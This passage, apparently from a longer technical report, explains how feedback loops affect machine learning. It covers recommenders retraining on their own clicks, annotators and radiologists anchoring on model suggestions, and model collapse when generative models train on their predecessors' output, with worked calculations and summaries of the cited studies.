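Researchers can't settle these disagreements with old click logs because, as Chaney and colleagues point out, clicks collected under one recommender favour similar recommenders in later tests. They mention MovieLens, whose website recommends films by comparing users' past ratings, so tests on its data probably overstate how well methods that do the same work. The lenders in earlier sections had a similar problem when they tested new models on borrowers the old model had approved.

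Tests that include retraining are rare. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, cite a survey of popularity bias in which 115 of 127 studies used offline tests without updating the model. In their own search, they found 24 studies that tested a remedy for bias in a repeated simulation or on live users.

In April and May 2019, Spotify tested how personalised suggestions affect the variety of podcasts people play, using 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. Holtz and colleagues compared two versions of a row of ten suggested podcasts. A randomly chosen group got suggestions based on their music listening, while the others got the most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country. Personalised suggestions raised podcast streams per user by 29%. Among people who played any podcasts, they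 reduced the variety of categories each person listened to by about 11% on the researchers' measure, but increased differences between listeners by 6%.

Spotify's result is the opposite of what Barlacchi and colleagues found for Amazon in their first simulation. Spotify calculated both sets of suggestions beforehand and didn't update them during the two weeks, so the result isn't evidence about retraining. The effects shrank quickly once the experiment ended.

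In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), who all worked at Netflix, analyse a 60-day experiment that the company ran in 2025 with more than 8.5 million subscribers. One group kept the recommender as it stood at the start, and the other got every improvement Netflix introduced during the experiment. The improvements increased total viewing and shifted viewing from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones, with little effect on the most obscure.

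They argue that a recommender suggests blockbusters when it has too little data on a user's other interests. Suppose 30% of users would most enjoy a moderately popular title. If the system identifies 60% of them, the remaining 12% of all users get a blockbuster. A better algorithm can identify more of these users from the same number of clicks, which reduces popularity bias. Obscure titles benefit less because the algorithm has few clicks on them to learn from and few people would rank them first.

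*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) provides the closest evidence from a live platform of a recommender learning from exposure that its operator had arranged. It describes a public-health campaign by a short-video platform that wanted people to stop watching late at night. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted the ranking of videos of celebrities telling viewers to go to sleep for a randomly chosen group of users. Those users' late-night viewing rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and their total use of the platform rose by 2.18%. Their use remained higher for weeks after the platform removed the boost.

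Luo and colleagues argue that the old recommender had shown some users too little celebrity content for them to discover that they liked it. These users produced no data that could correct the mistake, just as creditworthy applicants produce none when a lender keeps refusing them. The campaign supplied the missing clicks, and the recommender kept showing related videos. The researchers infer this from records of what users saw and how they responded. The records fit the explanation well, but the users may also have developed new habits of their own.

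None of these three experiments isolated the effect of retraining. Netflix's updates combined any effect of new data with better algorithms, and the short-video study randomised a temporary boost. To measure the feedback loop, a platform would need to retrain one model on clicks from its predecessor's recommendations and another on clicks from items chosen independently of the predecessor, then repeat this for several generations.

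Splitting users into two test groups isn't enough if both groups' clicks train the same model. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) reports a related problem in tests on the video platform Kwai, where both groups of users can see the same creators' videos, so extra exposure in one group affects the other. Kwai therefore divided the creators into separate groups as well. Creators can still take a long time to change how often they post, so a single experiment may miss the change.

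### Why simulations and live experiments can disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study compares. Spotify's control group saw a list of the most popular podcasts, so almost any personalised list would have spread listening more widely. Netflix compared its recommender with a slightly older version. In both cases the newer recommender might still concentrate demand more than having no recommender would. The studies also use different measures. Spotify counted podcast categories, while many simulations count individual items. Listeners could spread out across categories while still playing only the leading show in each.

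Simulated users are also easier to influence than real ones, who can ignore a bad suggestion. In Mansoury and colleagues' simulation, the chance that a user accepts a film depends only on its place in the list, so a popular film gains ratings even from people it doesn't suit. Aridor and colleagues' model lets users ignore suggestions, so someone offered a blockbuster that doesn't suit them may watch nothing, and the recommender gains no click.

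New items can change an established ranking if they get some exposure. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility* (2026) simulates posts on social networks. In one type of network, ranking posts by overall popularity gave exposure to 29% of creators in runs of 30 steps but 67% in runs of 90, because new posts kept replacing old ones. At first, a ranking filtered by whom users follow spread attention more evenly across creators than the overall popularity ranking did, but by 90 steps it spread attention less evenly.

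People also find things without the recommender. Recommendations account for about 80% of viewing on Netflix, according to Aridor and colleagues. Suppose the other 20% of exposure in the two-film example comes from searches and friends, and is split evenly between A and B. If the recommender divides the rest in proportion to clicks, the carry-over factor drops from 1 to 0.8, and A's 5-point advantage falls to 4 points, then to 3.2.

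Under the square rule, the factor near an even split drops only from 2 to 1.6. A's lead still grows, but its share of the exposure levels off at about 89% instead of approaching 100%. Outside discovery would do less to correct the imbalance if people mostly searched for titles that were already popular.

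## Human labellers who see the model's answer first

Clicks are a by-product of using a service, but other labels come from people whose job is to supply them, such as moderators who judge whether a comment is toxic, researchers who sort interview quotes by theme, and radiologists who grade scans. Many now see a model's answer before giving their own, because correcting an answer ought to take less work than producing one. But people tend to stay close to the first plausible answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring, so a label can contain a model's mistake even after a person has checked it.

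In the simplest arrangement, the labeller starts with a form the model has already filled in. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement* (2025) examines how annotators edited a model's suggested segments and labels for videos. They moved boundaries, changed labels, and split or merged segments, but deleted none of the suggestions. The paper cautions that even active editing can be a form of anchoring, because the annotators still worked from the model's structure.

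With a review queue, the model's output also determines which cases a person sees. Suppose a model mislabels 200 of 1,000 comments, and the 300 labels with the lowest confidence go to a moderator. If 120 of the mistakes are in the queue, the other 80 go into the next training set however careful the moderator is. The mix of cases in the queue may also affect the person's judgement. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that when AI sorts mammograms by risk, some reading lists contain more cancers than usual, which may shift a radiologist's threshold without her noticing.

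Paid annotators can also consult a language model on their own. Those who earn a fixed sum per item have a reason to paste each item into a chatbot and submit the reply, which the developer then records as a human judgement.

### What copying does over several generations

Suppose labellers copy the model's answer with probability c and otherwise judge for themselves. If the model is wrong on a share m of cases and people on their own are wrong on a share h, then

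label error = c·m + (1 − c)·h.

With a model error of 20%, a human error of 5% and c = 0.8, the labels are wrong 17% of the time. If the successor reproduces these labels exactly, its error is also 17%, and the next generation of labels has an error of 14.6%. If each round of training adds e percentage points of new error, the recurrence is

m(t+1) − h = c·(m(t) − h) + e.

The factor c measures how much of the model's error above the human error carries over to the next model. If c is below 1, the model's error settles at h + e/(1 − c).

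| Copying rate c | New error per round | Model error after 1 generation | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | none | 17% | 14.6% | 9.9% | 6.6% | falls to 5% |
| 0.8 | 2 points | 19% | 18.2% | 16.6% | 15.5% | settles at 15% |
| 0.5 | 2 points | 14.5% | 11.8% | 9.3% | 9.0% | settles at 9% |
| 1 | none | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | stays at 20% |
| 1 | 2 points | 22% | 24% | 30% | 40% | keeps rising |

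When c is 1, the labels contain no human judgement and nothing corrects the model.

Copying can also reduce label errors. If the model is wrong 3% of the time and people are wrong 10% of the time, labellers who copy the model's answer 80% of the time (c = 0.8) produce labels with a 4.4% error rate, less than half the rate of people working alone.

The calculation assumes that every case has a right answer, that labellers copy wrong suggestions as readily as right ones, and that their own judgement stays the same however long they work with the model. It also assumes that each successor trains only on the latest labels and learns all their mistakes, whereas a real model can average out mistakes that follow no pattern. Experiments give some idea of how far these assumptions hold.

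### Suggestions on matters of interpretation

*Just Put a Human in the Loop* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 annotators produced over 7,000 annotations. In the main part, annotators read 200 quotes from conversations in New York about health and Covid vaccination, and chose among 20 labels such as "Family & Friends" and "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some annotators worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI.

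The annotators' majority labels matched 40% of the suggestions when the annotators hadn't seen them, and between 81% and 87% when they had, depending on whether the suggestions appeared as plain text, text marked as coming from AI, or highlighted options. In the copying model, this rise corresponds to a majority that copies between 68% and 78% of the time.

GPT-4's measured performance rose accordingly, although the model hadn't changed. Its F1 score, which balances missed labels against wrongly added ones and has a maximum of 1, averaged .47 against the unaided labels and .79 against the assisted ones. A developer who used the assisted labels as an answer key would be marking the model partly against its own answers. The open model Llama's score rose about as much, from .44 to .79, when measured against labels made with its own suggestions.

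The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude about the speakers. Unaided annotators found 4 quotes in which people said they based their vaccine decision on data, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found 19. Annotators in the GPT-4 conditions averaged 66 to 79 seconds per annotation, compared with 54 seconds for unaided annotators, though part of the difference may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. The assisted annotators reported more confidence in their answers.

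Schroeder and colleagues show that the suggestions moved the labels towards GPT-4's, but not that every label got worse. These labels are matters of interpretation, so the unaided majority isn't necessarily right. Specialists who know the community might resist the suggestions more than the crowdworkers in the study did.

A majority vote does little to prevent errors when everyone sees the same suggestion. Suppose five people choose between two labels, and each is independently wrong 5% of the time. Their majority is wrong only about 0.1% of the time. But if each person copies the model's suggestion 80% of the time and otherwise judges independently, each has an 81% chance of repeating a wrong suggestion, and the majority repeats it 95% of the time. If the model is wrong 20% of the time, the majority's labels are wrong 19% of the time, compared with 17% for a single labeller. Once labellers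 copy more than about 47% of the time, a majority vote is more likely than a single labeller to repeat a wrong suggestion.

Agreement between annotators, a common measure of label quality, is misleading for the same reason. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *Modernizing Ground Truth*, point out that annotators can agree perfectly while sharing a misconception.

Annotators who secretly use chatbots create this problem even if they choose different ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three leading models from different companies on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of .77 between their errors, compared with a typical .1 to .3 between human forecasters. Two annotators who consult different models may therefore make the same mistake, and the developer will take their agreement as confirmation. A developer can also inherit errors from a competitor's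 model in this way.

### Catching a wrong suggestion

People catch more errors in a suggestion when they can check it against evidence in front of them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to review greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and planted errors in them. Participants caught 82% of the errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the rules for what counts as a valid figure.

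Participants also rejected some correct suggestions. In one case, only 21% accepted a correct figure. Understanding why it was correct required knowing two ways to account for emissions from purchased electricity. Human review made the labels for that item much worse than the suggestion.

Beck and colleagues also tested what makes reviewers more careful. A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no meaningful effect, and neither did starting with three wrong suggestions instead of three right ones. When reviewers had to supply the correct figure for every suggestion they rejected, they rejected fewer suggestions, both right and wrong. Accuracy was 68% with this requirement and 66% without it, but the difference disappeared once the researchers took other factors into account. Attitudes to AI mattered more, with reviewers who viewed it favourably overlooking more of its errors than sceptics did,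 even though every question had a definite answer.

Radiologists also follow wrong advice, though they have far more training than crowdworkers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

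The results allow a rough estimate of c. In the copying model, people mislabel a share c + (1 − c)·h of the cases where the suggestion is wrong, and (1 − c)·h of those where it is right. Subtracting the second share from the first gives c, whatever the human error rate h.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Implied c |
|---|---|---|---|
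| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.60 |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.57 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.37 |

These estimates may be too high. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers didn't test the radiologists without AI, so the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may simply have been harder to read. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review from October 2026, adds that the AI system was simulated, so the figures can't be applied directly to medical practice.

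A smaller study published in July 2026 did include unaided readings and used a commercial AI tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers working alone found a median of 71% of the cancers that the tool had missed, but only 39% when they saw its output. This corresponds to a copying rate of about 0.45. The readers did not follow the tool's false alarms, however. They correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases it had flagged, up from 21% without it.

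An AI's false alarms can mislead inexperienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 63% of a set of brain scans as unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23% when the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both conditions. These percentages are imprecise because each group made only 30 readings per condition.

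A hospital that used such readings as training labels would mark some scans with missed cancers as healthy, unless a later diagnosis corrected the labels. The next model would then learn to miss the same kinds of cancer as the previous one.

### Retraining on predictions that clinicians trust

Adam and colleagues simulated how this kind of trust affects a model over many updates. They used records of about 31,000 stays in intensive care between 1996 and 2019, and models that predicted whether a patient would die. In their scenario, a false prediction of death can be self-fulfilling, because a clinician who trusts it may give the patient palliative care instead of treatment. When the model wrongly predicted that a survivor would die, the simulation copied that prediction into the new data as the patient's label, with a probability equal to the clinician's trust in the model. Deaths that the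 model missed were still labelled correctly, because those patients did die.

After each update, the researchers reset the model's cutoff so that it flagged 20% of the patients whom the data listed as survivors. A simplified calculation shows why this fails. Suppose clinicians trust the model completely and the hospital trains only on the latest data. The first model flags 20% of the true survivors, and all of them enter the data as deaths. The next model flags 20% of the remaining 80%, which is another 16% of the true survivors, on top of those the first model flagged. Its real false positive rate is therefore 36%. If the model's ranking of patients stays the same, the rate f in later generations follows

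f(t+1) = 20% + 0.8 × trust × f(t).

If clinicians fully trust the model, the rate rises from 36% to 49% and eventually approaches 100%. The carry-over factor is only 0.8, but each round adds so much new error that the model still becomes useless. If clinicians adopt half of the false alarms, the rate settles at 33%.

In the full simulation, the false positive rate also kept rising under complete trust, and partial trust slowed the rise. The AUC of a logistic regression model barely changed, because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the problem. Retraining on all past data was safer than retraining on the past year alone, since the older labels were still correct. A random forest that nobody updated after 1997 had a higher AUC than one updated every year on the altered labels.

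The most effective practical remedy was to drop from the new training data every patient the model had flagged. This came close to the best possible result, which required knowing exactly which labels were false. Adam and colleagues call the study a worst-case analysis. Real clinicians also see the patient, and they may stop trusting a model that raises too many false alarms.

### Answering before looking

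One precaution is to have people commit to an answer before they see the model's. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) does this when labelling the attributes of speakers in several languages. The model's answers were still useful afterwards for finding labels the annotators had overlooked, such as "vegetarian" for an Italian speaker who remarked that something didn't look vegetarian.

*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) had two annotators correct a model's emotion labels on 40 short texts, then assign labels without seeing the model's. Working blind took about 50% longer and reduced agreement only slightly, so the annotators went back to correcting the model's labels for another 160 texts. The small drop in agreement doesn't prove that the model's labels had little influence, since both annotators may have agreed with those labels on easy cases anyway.

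Answering first also doesn't protect labellers from what they learned on earlier items. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people saw each group of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers output "sad" 65% of the time.

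A new set of participants then judged 300 groups of faces. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could change their mind. When the network disagreed, they switched 33% of the time, compared with 11% for participants who saw other people's answers instead. More importantly, the network group's first answers also shifted, from "sad" 50% of the time before they worked with the network to 61% by the last block of trials. They had taken on about three-quarters of the network's bias. Participants who saw other people's answers showed no such drift.

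How much of a model's bias people absorb depends on the task. In a second experiment, 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. An algorithm that overstated the figure by 25 points raised their own estimates by only about 2 points, or 8% of its bias. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. So people can also learn from a good model. The copying model leaves this out because it keeps human error fixed.

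Participants also underestimated how much the biased algorithm had affected them. A warning may help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments with a fictitious diagnosis task, in which warnings reduced how much of an AI's bias people picked up. A developer who needs labels free of the model's influence would do better to use annotators who have never worked with it.

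### The claim that biases deepen with each generation

In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue that language models pass their biases to people, whose decisions then feed into the next models. They argue that this makes each new model more biased than the last. They cite hiring experiments in which participants followed a moderately biased system's racial preferences almost exactly and resisted only when the bias was extreme. They also cite studies that found stronger biases in newer models.

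Their article is a commentary, and none of the evidence it describes comes from training a second model on decisions the first had influenced. Newer models also differ from older ones in size, data and training methods, any of which could explain stronger biases. Even if feedback were the cause, growth over a few generations wouldn't show that the bias keeps growing, since it could still level off later.

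A bias compounds only if the share of it that people absorb, multiplied by the factor by which training amplifies it, is more than 1. Glickman and Sharot measured both on the face task. Their network turned a bias of 3 points into one of 15, a fivefold increase, and people absorbed three-quarters of that, for a combined factor of nearly 4. Another round would probably have made the bias worse, until the network called almost every group of faces sad. They also found that the network amplified the bias because the human answers were so inconsistent. When they trained it on accurate labels with the same 3-point bias, its own bias stayed at 3 points. The combined factor would then be about 0.75, and the bias would fade. Compounding is therefore plausible for hard, ambiguous judgements but not as a general rule, and nobody ran the further rounds to check.

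Spiro looked for signs that AI bias had reached people outside the laboratory. He compared the crowd's forecasts on 179 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, before ChatGPT launched in November 2022 with those from February 2023 onwards. The crowd had moved towards the answers that language models give, but mostly because the models' answers and the crowd's later forecasts were both closer to what eventually happened. After allowing for this, the crowd had closed only about 2% of the gap between its old forecast and the models' answer, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The margin of error extends to about 7%, far below the copying rates in the labelling experiments.

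This is a weak test of the claim, however. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and many of the later forecasts may date from only a few months after ChatGPT appeared. It also measured whether people's forecasts moved toward those of later models, which the forecasters couldn't yet have consulted. Metaculus users are unusually skilled, with an average squared error about half that of the best model tested. Their forecasts also differ from labels in that events eventually settle each question, so a model trained on the outcomes wouldn't inherit the forecasters' mistakes.

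## Generative models trained on their predecessors' output

Language models learn by predicting the next word, so each word in a text is the label for the words before it. If an earlier model wrote the text, that model supplied both the features and the labels. There may be no human check on these labels, whereas a moderator who sees a model's suggestion can still reject it.

In the simplest version of this loop, a developer trains a model on human writing, then trains each later model on a large sample of text from the one before it. The output may lose variety as rare words, facts and styles drop out, or it may stay varied but inherit a systematic bias, such as mentioning one political party too often. Most research on the loop concerns lost variety and random error, and the usual remedy for those problems can make a bias last longer.

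### How sampling removes variety

Suppose a word makes up 0.1% of human writing, and the first model reproduces that frequency exactly. The developer draws 1,000 words from the model. The chance that this word is not among them is

(1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 0.37.

A successor that simply copies the frequencies in its training data then gives the word a probability of zero, so without other data the word never returns. A word that survives the first draw can still disappear in the second. The overall chance of losing the word is about 53% after two generations and 84% after ten.

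A larger sample makes this word less likely to be missed, but rarer words can still be missed. A word expected to appear once in the sample has a 37% chance of not appearing at all, whether the sample contains a thousand words or a trillion.

The sampling isn't biased against rare words. A word with a frequency of 0.1% appears 1.6 times on average in the samples that contain it, which makes up for the samples that lack it. Its average frequency over many repetitions of the whole experiment stays at 0.1%. But a developer runs the experiment only once, and in that run words vanish and don't come back. If the loop continues long enough, only one word remains.

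Real language models don't exactly reproduce the word frequencies in their training data. They usually give some probability to words that don't appear there, which can keep a rare word from disappearing but also allows combinations that nobody would write.

Continuous values narrow in a similar way. Suppose each model is a normal distribution, fitted by maximum likelihood to 100 samples from the model before it. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the samples most probable. Here, that means using the sample's mean, and using the average squared distance from that mean as the variance. Because the mean comes from the same 100 values, it lies slightly closer to them than the true mean does, and the variance comes out too low:

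expected new variance = (99/100) × old variance.

After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original. The median is only about 13%. The expected value is higher because the variance happens to stay high in a few runs.

Statisticians often correct the formula by dividing by 99 instead of 100. This makes each estimate right on average, but the distribution still narrows.

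| After 100 generations, relative to the original variance | Divide by 100 | Divide by 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance, average of many runs | 37% | 100% |
| Variance, typical run | 13% | 36% |
| Squared drift of the mean, average of many runs | 63% | 100% |
| Squared drift in the long run | levels off at 100% | grows without limit |

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) proposes defining collapse by what happens in a single run, because nobody can afford to train a long series of large language models many times and average the results.

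### The 2024 experiment and the argument over definitions

The best-known study of this loop, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), describes an early stage of model collapse, in which a model loses the rare parts of the data, and a late stage, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data. The researchers attribute collapse to finite samples, models that may be too simple to represent the data, and training that may not find the best version of the model. They prove that finite samples alone are enough in a simple case. When each generation fits a normal distribution to a fixed number of samples from the previous one, using the corrected formula for sample variance, the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1.

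For the language experiment, the researchers further trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. This lowered its perplexity on held-out articles from 115 to 34. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The researchers then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model continue each block. The continuations became the next model's training set, equal in size to the original. They repeated this for nine generations and ran the whole experiment five times.

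When generations after the first trained on no original text, perplexity on real articles worsened by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, perplexity worsened only slightly, but these runs made ten passes over the data instead of five, so the two results aren't fully comparable. Later models produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, along with some that it would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

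Part of the loss probably came from generating the text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing them at random. Even a perfect model would produce unusually predictable text this way, just as a classifier that always picks the likelier label would label everyone a nurse in a group where two-thirds are. The researchers suspected that repeated phrases explained the result, so they penalised repetition, but perplexity then doubled.

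Whether such a result counts as collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. In three of them, collapse means that a model's error on real data rises catastrophically, rises at all, or rises without limit. The other five define it as variance shrinking to zero, rare items disappearing, whole categories vanishing or blurring together, models producing things with no counterpart in the real data, or extra data no longer improving a model at the usual rate.

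Two teams disagreed about whether one series of face-generating models had collapsed. The models' error score had doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the score had risen, while another team looked at the same graph and concluded that the models had avoided collapse, because the score had stopped rising.

The definitions of collapse can also give conflicting results for a single calculation. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that Shumailov and colleagues' normal distributions move ever further from the original because the mean wanders, not because rare values are lost. The uncorrected variance formula used in the table, which divides by 100 instead of 99, makes the variance disappear faster but keeps the expected drift limited. It therefore avoids collapse defined as unlimited error but speeds up collapse defined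 as lost variety.

Schaeffer and colleagues also calculate how long total collapse, in which only one outcome remains, would take if models simply copied frequencies. The expected number of generations is proportional to the sample size multiplied by the entropy of the original distribution, a measure of its variety. For datasets as large as the web, they estimate that developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. However, rare items start to disappear in the first generation.

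### Replacing old data or keeping it

In these experiments and proofs, each generation trains only, or almost only, on its predecessor's output. This scheme is called "replace". In the alternative, called "accumulate", the developer keeps all the earlier data, including the original human data, and adds each generation's output to it.

Linear regression shows why the choice matters. Suppose each generation gets a batch of the same size with the same inputs, and the current model supplies the labels, with some random noise. Fitting one batch gives coefficients with a random error ε, whose expected square is v. Under replace, the next model inherits its predecessor's error and adds a new one:

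θ(t+1) = θ(t) + ε(t+1).

The errors are independent, so their expected squares add up to t·v after t generations. Under accumulate, the newest batch makes up only 1/(t+1) of the pool:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + ε(t+1)/(t+1).

The expected squared error is then v·(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²), which never exceeds v·π²/6, or about 1.64v.

| Generation | Squared error under replace | Squared error under accumulate |
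|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00v | 1.00v |
| 5 | 5.00v | 1.46v |
| 10 | 10.00v | 1.55v |
| 100 | 100.00v | 1.63v |

The carry-over factor is 1 in both columns because every model inherits its predecessor's error in full. Accumulation helps only by shrinking the new error that each generation adds.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) analysed linear models of this kind and ran experiments. They concluded that collapse, meaning error that rises without limit, does not occur when data accumulate. In all their experiments the models generated data by random sampling, and they left other methods for later work. In *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) proves such results for individual runs, not only for averages. He shows that for linear regression and normal distributions, collapse is practically certain unless developers retain the data or the amount of data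 grows fast enough. For a normal distribution, if the sample size starts at 100 and doubles in each generation, the expected loss of variance never exceeds about 2%.

Accumulation also protects rare words that appear in the original sample, because the original texts stay in the pool, but it does not bring back words that the sample missed. A word's share of the pool still drifts at random before it settles, much as the shares of incident records did in the urn model of police patrols.

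Even a limited error can leave the final model worse than one trained on the real data alone. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, note that this can happen when accumulation floods the training set with synthetic data (data that a model generated). They propose weighting the two kinds of data differently, which requires knowing which data are synthetic. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a stricter analysis by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, in which the harm persists unless the synthetic share of the training data shrinks towards zero. Much of this conflict again comes from different definitions, since one side asks whether the error stays limited and the other asks whether it is as low as it would be with real data alone.

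### How much new human data is enough

The regression example adds no real data after the first batch, but people keep adding new text to the web. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, work out how much of this new text a developer needs if nobody can tell it apart from a model's output. They study a normal distribution with several dimensions. In each round, the developer adds a batch that mixes fresh real samples with samples from the current model, then refits the mean and the variances to the whole pool.

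Let r(t) be the real share of the batch in round t, n(t) the batch's size and N(t+1) the size of the pool once the batch is in it. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the fitted distribution approaches the true one if, and only if, the sum

r(1)·n(1)/N(2) + r(2)·n(2)/N(3) + r(3)·n(3)/N(4) + …

grows without limit. Each term is the share of the pool that consists of real data from that round. If the sum is finite, the new real data eventually become too thin to wash out the early errors.

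Any fixed real share meets this condition, even 1%. The share can also shrink towards zero if it does so slowly enough. With batches of equal size, a share that falls like 1/ln t meets the condition, but one that falls like 1/√t does not. After 1,000 rounds, these shares are about 14% and 3%. With no new real data, the mean's expected squared error stays between one and two times its starting value.

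The condition describes what happens after infinitely many rounds. A developer who will retrain ten or twenty times cares more about how fast the error shrinks, and Turgeman and Tirer find that this rate changes sharply when half of each batch is real. If more than half is real, the squared error of the mean shrinks in proportion to 1/N, as it would with purely real data. It shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/N^(2r), if less than half is real.

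| Real share of each new batch | Growth in the pool needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|
| over 50% | 2 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 10% | 32 times |
| 1% | about 10^15 times |

The error rises at first when only a small share of the data is real. In simulations that started with 20 real samples, each round added a batch of ten samples. When 90% of each batch was synthetic, the squared error rose by 25% before it began to fall. When 99% was synthetic, it rose by 62%.

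Turgeman and Tirer then tried the same scheme on a diffusion model, which generates images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They trained it repeatedly on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Without real photographs in the batches, the images never improved, though the damage remained limited. When every batch included some real photographs, the images stayed better than the first model's, but the improvement eventually stopped if most of each batch was synthetic. The theory doesn't predict this, and Turgeman and Tirer suggest that their simple model and training method may be responsible.

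*Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (February 2026) reaches a similar result for a much wider range of models. Suppose a model trained on n clean samples gets within a distance of about n^(−p) of the true distribution. If real data makes up a share r of each round and all data is kept, the paper proves that the distance after t rounds shrinks at least as fast as t^(−p) or t^(−r), whichever is slower, apart from a logarithmic factor when the two are equal. For the mean of a normal distribution, p is one half, so the rate changes at r = 1/2, as Turgeman and Tirer found. The proof doesn't directly cover cross-entropy, the measure of error that developers use to train most language models.

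The paper also includes a language experiment in which a 125-million-parameter model trained for 50 rounds on blocks of Wikipedia text. With no real text, the variety of its output fell almost to zero and its perplexity on real articles rose steadily. With 10% real text in each round, its output stayed varied and its perplexity kept improving. The real blocks were new each round, so the model also learned from a growing supply of human writing. The experiment had no comparison model trained on the real blocks alone, so it can't show whether the other 90% helped or hurt.

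Diffusion models have a result of their own, for a scheme in which each generation trains on fresh real data and the latest model's output but discards everything older. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) show that an error made m generations ago counts for only

(1 − r)^(2m)

of its original size, as long as the errors are small. They measure error on a scale that behaves like a squared distance, so the carry-over factor for the distance itself is 1 − r, the synthetic share of the data. Taori and Hashimoto's photo-tagging model has the same factor.

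| Real share r | Old error left after 1 generation | After 5 generations | Long-run total if each generation adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 35% | 5.3 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.1% | 1.3 |
| 90% | 1% | almost none | 1.0 |

The totals are only a guide, because the theorem holds up to constant factors and an additional bias term. Khelifa and colleagues also prove that if every generation adds an error above some minimum size, the model never matches the real distribution, whatever the share of fresh data. Fresh data limit the errors a model inherits but can't correct new ones made in training.

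A model trained on web data learns from the output of many other models as well as its own predecessors. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network with an arrow from each model to every model that learns from it. A source is stable if it doesn't change, like a collection of human data or a model that nobody retrains. In one of their examples, a model that learns only from itself collapses. A second model learns from both the first and a stable source, and it also collapses because the first keeps passing it growing errors. A third model learns only from the output of a fourth, but it avoids collapse because the fourth learns from stable sources.

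This explains how a developer can train a small model entirely on a larger one's answers (distillation) without setting off a runaway loop. The theory concerns models that are all trained to learn the same distribution, so it doesn't cover sources that are stable but biased.

### When the problem is bias instead of lost variety

The results above assume that the real data are sound. If every batch of real data has the same bias, repeated training converges on the biased distribution, as explained in the first section, and neither corrects the bias nor makes it worse. A model can therefore keep all its variety and pass every test for collapse, yet still have the same bias as its data.

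The February 2026 paper also covers the case where data collectors notice the problem and improve later batches. If the bias in new real data shrinks like t^(−q), the distance between the model and the truth shrinks at least as fast as the slowest of t^(−p), t^(−q) and t^(−r), again apart from a logarithmic factor. Better collection therefore helps only until the share of real data becomes the limiting factor. At the guaranteed rate for r = 0.1, halving the distance takes about 1,000 times as many rounds, even if the new real data are perfect.

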